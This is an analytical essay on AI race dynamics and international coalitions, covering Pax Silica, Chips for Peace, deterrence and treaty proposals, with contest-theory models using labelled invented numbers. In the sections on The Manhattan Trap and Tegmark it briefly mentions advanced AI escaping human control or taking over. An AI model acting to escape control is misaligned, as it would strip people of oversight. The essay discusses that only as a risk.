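Some people want the American side to become a single actor too. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. *The Manhattan Trap* argues against such a national project because it could provoke the conflict it is meant to win.

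In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought examined whether Western AGI projects should merge. It finds the overall effect on racing unclear, because a merger would end the race among Western labs but might make China race harder. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would be easier to guard, with more help from the government, but would be a more tempting target for spies. Forethought leans against a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. With several labs, no single group controls the most powerful technology, and each lab's customers and staff can go elsewhere.

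Tullock's contest formula shows when a merger would calm or intensify a race. In an example with invented values, two American labs and one Chinese lab compete for a prize worth 1 to each of them. The formula for equal rivals gives a total effort of 2/3, so each lab exerts 2/9 and has a one-in-three chance of winning.

Now the American labs merge into a project that values the prize at V, while the Chinese lab still values it at 1. If total effort is E, the Chinese lab stops adding effort when the American project's spending equals E². The American project stops when V times the Chinese lab's spending equals E². The two amounts add up to E, which gives

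E = V/(1 + V)

This is less than 2/3 if V is below 2, and more than 2/3 if V is above 2.

| | American effort | Chinese effort | Total effort | American chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Merged, V = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Merged, V = 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Merged, V = 2 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Merged, V = 3 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75% |

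An ordinary commercial merger might leave V near 1, since the new company would compete for the same customers as each old one. V would be 2 if the project counted both labs' stakes in full, as the cohesive alliances did in the earlier example. If a government took over the labs because it believed that whoever wins in AI wins overall, it would add military power and national prestige to the stakes, which could push V well above 2.

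The last two columns are equal in every row, so in this model a merger calms the race only if it also lowers America's chance of winning. A government that merges the labs to beat China would want V above 2, where total effort rises. People who support a merger for safety therefore want a different project from those who support it to win, even if both groups back the same bill.

A merger reduces total effort over a wider range of V when the United States starts with more labs. With four labs instead of two, total effort before the merger is 4/5, and a merger reduces it as long as V is below 4. China's response could narrow that range. If a merger of two labs persuaded China's government to value the prize as highly as the American project does, total effort would be V/2, and the merger would calm the race only if V were below 1.33. With V at 2 on both sides, total effort would be 1, which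 is 50 percent more than before the merger, and America's chance of winning would fall from 67 to 50 percent.

The model counts all effort as speed, so it leaves out spending on safety. A merged project that no longer feared a domestic rival could move some of its staff to safety research, which might make even a large V less dangerous than it looks in the table. The model also leaves out spillovers. Labs learn from each other's papers, products and former employees, and a secret national project would cut off both Chinese labs and university safety researchers from much of this. Pooling chips and ending duplicate work would make each unit of effort more productive. If the gain were 50 percent, the threshold for calming the race would fall from 2 to 1.33.

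Total effort is an imperfect measure of danger as well. The merger in the table with the least total effort leaves the two countries exactly level. If the danger comes mainly from close rivals rushing, that could be worse than a harder race with a clear leader, as long as the leader used its advantage to take more care. The figures also leave out Forethought's main objection, which is that even a project that completely calmed the race would leave one organisation in control of the result.

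## Governing AI through coalitions of states

Countries that cannot win an AI race alone can form a coalition, pooling their chips and money and adopting common rules. Their cooperation may be defection at the world level, because it can push the states left outside to build a rival bloc. The main coalition designs differ most in what they offer the states outside.

### An entente of democracies

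The best-known design is the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei set out in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing the supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition would use this advantage to achieve military superiority (the stick) and would share the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) with a growing group of countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy.

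The adversaries would join last. Amodei expects that, once isolated, they would eventually be better off giving up the competition with democracies in return for the benefits of joining. They could therefore join only after conceding the race. A government that sees the promotion of democracy as a threat to its survival might prefer to race harder while it still can.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of US allies, and places it at one end of the range of possible policies. Amodei's plan starts near that end but would widen the club over time. No government has founded an entente on his terms, and his position has shifted. In a January 2026 essay, he demanded that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies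 must protect themselves from their own AI*. By September he also wanted agreements with authoritarian governments.

### Pax Silica

The coalition that exists, Pax Silica, is about supply chains. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom founded it on 12 December 2025 (Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026). It had 24 members by late June 2026 (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). They include the European Union, for which the Commission signed that month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

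The founding declaration, reprinted in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, covers topics from minerals and energy to frontier models. Its signatories say they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also intend to coordinate against dumping and state-backed overcapacity, and to keep sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern". The declaration sets no safety standard for AI models and no limit on how fast anyone develops them.

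A second declaration, which 35 countries signed in June, instead commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

On 15 November, ten members signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration, with five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Neither the EU nor any of its member states is on the list. According to Radar Digital, the declaration imposes no immediate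 trade restrictions (*U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). In March the State Department had announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

Unlike Amodei's entente of democracies, Pax Silica includes Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan, none of which is a democracy. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* finds that it selects members more for what they can contribute than earlier American schemes did, and that it is more inclined to strike deals. A country with money, minerals or a useful port can therefore join fairly easily, but there is no published way for China to join. China's Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the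 Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. A state newspaper would probably have objected to any American-led group, so the article is weak evidence of how Beijing will act. It does show that the November declaration was not received as neutral in China, even though it never names the country.

### Chips for Peace

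*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes using the same control over chips to enforce safety rules instead. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML can build the machines needed to print them.

Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes and to sharing the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members. They would also commit to stopping non-members from undercutting these efforts, relying mainly on export controls on chips and cloud computing. Most states willing to make these commitments could join. A member that broke them would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

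Benefit sharing, regulation and export controls depend on each other. The benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the controls stop states from avoiding that burden by staying out. But a state could take its share of chips and model weights and then leave the agreement. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that are generous but of little use to a state that leaves. Subsidised access to a model in someone else's data centre would meet both conditions because the host can switch it off, though a state that relied on it would depend on the host's goodwill.

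O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies may join, but warns that the scheme would be seriously weakened if China succeeded in building its own chip industry and were not admitted. In late 2026, the restrictions on outsiders are in place without the safety rules they were meant to protect. Many of the countries that O'Keefe lists as key suppliers now belong to Pax Silica, and the United States controls exports, but its president opposes robust regulation of AI.

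### Deterrence, middle powers and open treaties

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that does not require states to join a coalition. They expect rivals to sabotage a state that bids for AI dominance, first through covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, in the extreme, through physical attacks on its data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The strategy would also keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, a goal that rivals share. It offers other states no membership, because it relies on deterrence that already exists between the large powers.

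This reasoning counts against the entente. If rivals are willing to sabotage a bid for dominance, a coalition that openly seeks a decisive lead gives them a reason to attack before that lead is secure. Sabotage also endangers allies, because a country that hosts another's data centres becomes a target in a dispute about models it does not control.

Other proposals would have middle powers take the lead. These are countries with real leverage but no top-tier frontier lab. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition whose members would renounce superintelligence, verify each other's compliance and put pressure on anyone who pursued it, including superpowers. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom have leverage because they all supply things the chip industry needs. But by late 2026 all five were in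 Pax Silica, which is led by the United States, one of the two states such a coalition would have to restrain. India has also joined, though Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects American technology to face homegrown competition there because India wants its own AI. A middle power can easily want a sovereign AI industry without wanting to stop superintelligence.

Treaties open to all states range from strict ones to ones that require almost nothing. A draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a pact that caps the computing power used in training and monitors large clusters of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which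 states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. It also suggests that the United States and its allies could run frontier training in one large joint project.

No government has signed anything of that kind, but many signed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. MeriTalk reports that the signatories include the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, China, Iran and Russia. The declaration's seven "pillars" include access to AI resources, economic growth and secure AI.

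### What allies fear from each other

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two risks that members of an alliance face. One is abandonment, when an ally fails to support them, and the other is entrapment, when an ally drags them into a conflict over interests they do not share. Reducing one risk tends to raise the other. A country that commits itself firmly is less likely to lose its ally, but its support also makes it safer for the ally to act recklessly. Firm commitment may also deter the opponent or alarm it, and the country can't be sure which it will do.

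Snyder wrote about military alliances, but both fears also fit AI coalitions. A recent example of abandonment came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, as The National reports. Pax Silica grew to 24 members that same month, so the order cut off citizens of countries that had just signed up for access to American technology. The cut-off does not seem to have lasted, since Anthropic describes Fable 5.2, the successor it released in November, as generally available. But a partner that has lost access once has a reason to keep a second supplier, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that the UAE already works with China on its AI capacity.

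In a case of entrapment, a Dutch or Korean supplier that joined American export controls to protect the lead of American labs would lose Chinese customers and might face Chinese retaliation. If the American government then decided to race harder, its allies would share the danger without having had a say in the decision.

Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argue in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) that when there are several great powers, states that believe attack has the advantage bind themselves tightly to their allies, because one ally's quick defeat would leave the rest exposed. Europe's powers did this in 1914 and followed one another into a general war. States that believe defence has the advantage instead leave the fighting to others, hoping to save their own strength, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did in the 1930s.

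In AI, the theory implies that allies' behavior depends on how decisive they believe a lead would be. If they think the first country to build superintelligence wins everything, they will help their leading partner race, however rash its plans, because they cannot let it fall behind. If they think followers catch up within months, each will be tempted to leave the costs of export controls and safety research to someone else. Talk of a race that one side wins outright therefore raises the value of the prize and also ties allies to whichever partner is most eager to compete for it. Because the theory explains two wars chosen with hindsight, it is better at identifying this mechanism than at predicting its strength.

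### Allies who may fight over the prize

A more basic question in contest theory is why alliances form at all. Allies free ride on each other, and if they win, they may have to fight each other over the prize. Kai Konrad and co-authors call this the alliance puzzle.

The prospect of a later contest between allies can seriously weaken their alliance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Three countries compete under Tullock's formula for a prize worth 1. Alone, each spends 2/9, has a one-in-three chance of winning and expects a payoff of 1/9. Suppose two of them ally against the third. If they win, they will fight a second contest in which each spends 1/4 and has an even chance, so beating the outsider is worth only 1/4 to each of them. Together they spend 0.04 against the outsider's 0.16, which gives them a one-in-five chance of beating it.

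| What two of the countries do | Their combined chance of winning | Payoff to each | Payoff to the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete separately | 67% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ally, then fight over the prize | 20% | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Ally and split the prize, but free ride | 33% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Ally, split the prize and act as one | 50% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Ally, act as one, and both enjoy the whole prize | 67% | 0.44 | 0.11 |

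Allies who expect to quarrel with each other are far worse off than they would be without an alliance. Even peaceful and perfectly disciplined allies barely benefit if they have to divide what they win. They benefit greatly when both can enjoy the whole prize, as with protection from a common enemy. The cohesion dilemma also applies fully in this case, because disciplined allies commit more resources than loosely allied ones.

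Allies could share the security that powerful AI would bring, but they would have to divide the profits, the chips and control over the models. Most of the leading labs are currently American, and an ally that doubts it will get its share has less reason to contribute to the coalition.

Ke, Konrad and Morath found in *Brothers in Arms* that people in laboratories form more effective alliances than the theory predicts. But in their later experiment, *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2015), winning allies were more likely to fight each other when the peaceful split would have been unequal, and expecting such a fight made the alliance weaker against its outside enemy. Non-binding promises of non-aggression did not make a peaceful split more likely. If these results carry over to states, declaring that partners will have access to AI does little by itself, and a coalition that wants real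 effort from its junior members should fix their share in advance, in a form they can enforce.

### When penalties enlarge a coalition

Unlike the gains from conquest, the benefits of restraint also reach states that don't join the coalition. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can enforce a treaty, so it survives only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett found that such treaties tend to have few members when cooperation by everyone would achieve a great deal.

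Suppose each of ten countries would lose 3.5 by slowing its AI development, and each country that slows down gives all ten a safety benefit of 1. If everyone slows down, each gains a net 6.5. But a group gains from slowing down together only if it has at least four members. In a coalition of four, each member gains only 0.5, while each of the six outsiders gains 4. The coalition grows no larger because a fifth country's gain would fall from 4 to 1.5 if it joined. Members stay because if one left, the other three would stop slowing down and the benefit would vanish.

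William Nordhaus proposed clubs as a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). A club gives its members something that outsiders can't have, or penalises outsiders at little cost to itself. Nordhaus modelled a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside a climate agreement and found that a small tariff could hold together a large coalition that would otherwise fall apart.

If every coalition member in the example cuts trade with outsiders, each outsider loses 0.5 per member. If the outsiders form a bloc and trade with each other instead, that loss falls to 0.3.

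| Members so far | Payoff from joining | Staying out, no penalty | Staying out, penalty of 0.5 per member | Staying out, in a rival bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 4 | 5.6 |

With four members, the penalty is too weak to make outsiders join. With six, outsiders do better by joining, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the next, until all ten countries are in. A club of this kind therefore needs a large enough group to start together. If there is a rival bloc, outsiders prefer to stay out at every club size in the table, and a member of a six-country club gets 3.5 by defecting to the bloc, compared with 2.5 by staying.

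The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Barrett credits these restrictions with much of the treaty's success, and every country eventually joined. A country outside the treaty could end the restrictions on it by meeting the treaty's requirements, and substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be affordable.

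American chip controls on China depend on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese lab that stopped training larger models would still need a licence. A penalty that no change in conduct can end may weaken a rival, but it gives the rival no reason to show restraint. It also gives the rival a strong reason to make its own chips, which moves it from the fourth column of the table to the last. A penalty can encourage a rival to join the coalition only if the members state what would end it.

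The penalty must also do little harm to the members themselves. Chip makers lose sales, and some Pax Silica members have large Chinese markets to lose. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that signatories of one June text plan to explore exporting AI technology together and to expand access to computing power. Benefits like these attract countries without the losses that come from punishing anyone, and they can hold a club together as well as tariffs can. At present they reward countries for being trusted suppliers, so they enlarge the coalition without producing any restraint.

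### Whether a secure lead buys safety

The case for an exclusive coalition is that restraint requires a lead over rivals. A coalition far ahead can stop to test its models without being overtaken, and its rivals have more reason to accept its terms. Under Amodei's pacing plan, the extra time for safety work roughly equals the lead, so chip controls that lengthen the lead also give the coalition more time for that work. Amodei also makes a moral argument. He considers AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and thinks democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

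Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, replied in *The Hopium Wars* that if the West pursues the entente, China is virtually certain to race too, and both sides will cut corners. He calls this a suicide race. An arms race leaves the winner ahead of the loser, but here both sides would suffer enormous losses as soon as either built artificial general intelligence, because it is likely to arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

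A related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is that the reasons against racing to build superintelligence grow stronger along with the reason for it. People want to win the race because they think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If it would, rivals have a strong motive to attack before the race ends, the system is powerful enough to escape control, and whoever does control it could dominate their own country too.

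Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Each country would adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as they all have for drugs and aircraft, and would allow any tool that met them. Developers would have to show quantitatively that a general intelligence was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new drug. The standards would also cover the development of potentially uncontrollable systems. Once the United States and China had each adopted such standards, they would have a shared interest in making other countries follow.

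In a true suicide race, a government gains nothing by finishing first, so the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. The government keeps racing only because it believes it will stay in control. Tegmark notes that supporters of the entente agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that they will not lose control of theirs. Whether they are right is the main point of disagreement, and adding members to the coalition cannot resolve it.

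The other crux is which disaster is worse. One commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that people who fear permanent authoritarianism more than loss of control will favour the entente, and people with the opposite ranking will oppose it. A hypothetical example shows how the two cruxes combine. Suppose that without a coalition there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI and a 50 percent chance that an authoritarian state dominates. A coalition lowers the risk of authoritarian dominance to 20 percent, but the extra haste raises the risk of losing control to 25 percent. Because it lowers one risk by 30 points and raises the other by 15, the coalition is worth having only if authoritarian dominance is at least half as bad as loss of control. If it raised the risk of losing control only to 15 percent, it would be worth having as long as dominance was at least a sixth as bad.

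The argument depends largely on how much the coalition speeds up AI development, and that depends on what the coalition does as well as on whether it exists. Tegmark's "virtually guarantees" is too strong as a forecast, because China was investing heavily in AI before anyone proposed an entente and might race in any case. But Amodei wants the coalition to scale quickly, and a lead improves safety only if someone uses the extra time for safety work. Nothing in Pax Silica commits its members to do so. Tegmark's plan has a similar gap, because it relies on governments adopting strict standards out of self-interest, and the American government of late 2026 does not think such standards serve its interests.

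### Terms that outsiders could accept

A coalition that wants China to show restraint has to offer terms China might accept and be able to tell whether China keeps to them. The table compares the designs on these two requirements. Its entries are judgements based on the proposals, not measurements.

| Design | Terms for a rival such as China | How anyone would check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Entente | Stop competing, then share the benefits | No mutual inspection in the original plan |
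| Pax Silica | None published | No AI safety commitment to check |
| Chips for Peace | Accept common safety rules, if non-democracies may join | Inspectors, peer reviews and intelligence |
| Mutual deterrence | No need to join anything | Spying on rivals' large projects |
| Middle-power coalition | Renounce superintelligence like everyone else | Members verify each other, but can only watch outsiders |
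| Open treaty with limits | The same limits as the United States | Monitoring of chips and large data centres |
| New Delhi Declaration | Already signed | Nothing binding to check |

No current design does well on both counts. Those whose terms China has accepted or might accept either require very little or depend on inspections that do not yet exist, as O'Keefe acknowledges. Inspectors took decades to develop their methods for nuclear material, and chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium does. Hardware that reports how a chip has been used might allow reliable checks without exposing all of a country's secrets, but nobody knows how well it would withstand a determined state's attempts to defeat it. Chips for Peace also works best when private companies do most frontier development, because a government may regulate its companies honestly and still exempt its own military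 project.

Deterrence does not require trust, but it depends on good information even more than a treaty does. A state that does not know about a rival's project cannot threaten it in time, and one that mistakes an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance may attack without cause. Inspection would make deterrence safer and a treaty possible, so both approaches need much of the same inspection system.

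Of the proposed designs, Chips for Peace comes closest to what Barrett's and Nordhaus's work recommends, provided that the answer to O'Keefe's open question is yes. It begins with a group large enough to matter, it penalises outsiders, and a state can end the penalty by accepting the same rules as the members. The penalty is strongest while the allies still control the best chips, and each year of progress in China's chip industry makes it easier for states to stay out. If the coalition waits until its lead is secure before offering membership, outsiders may no longer need its chips.
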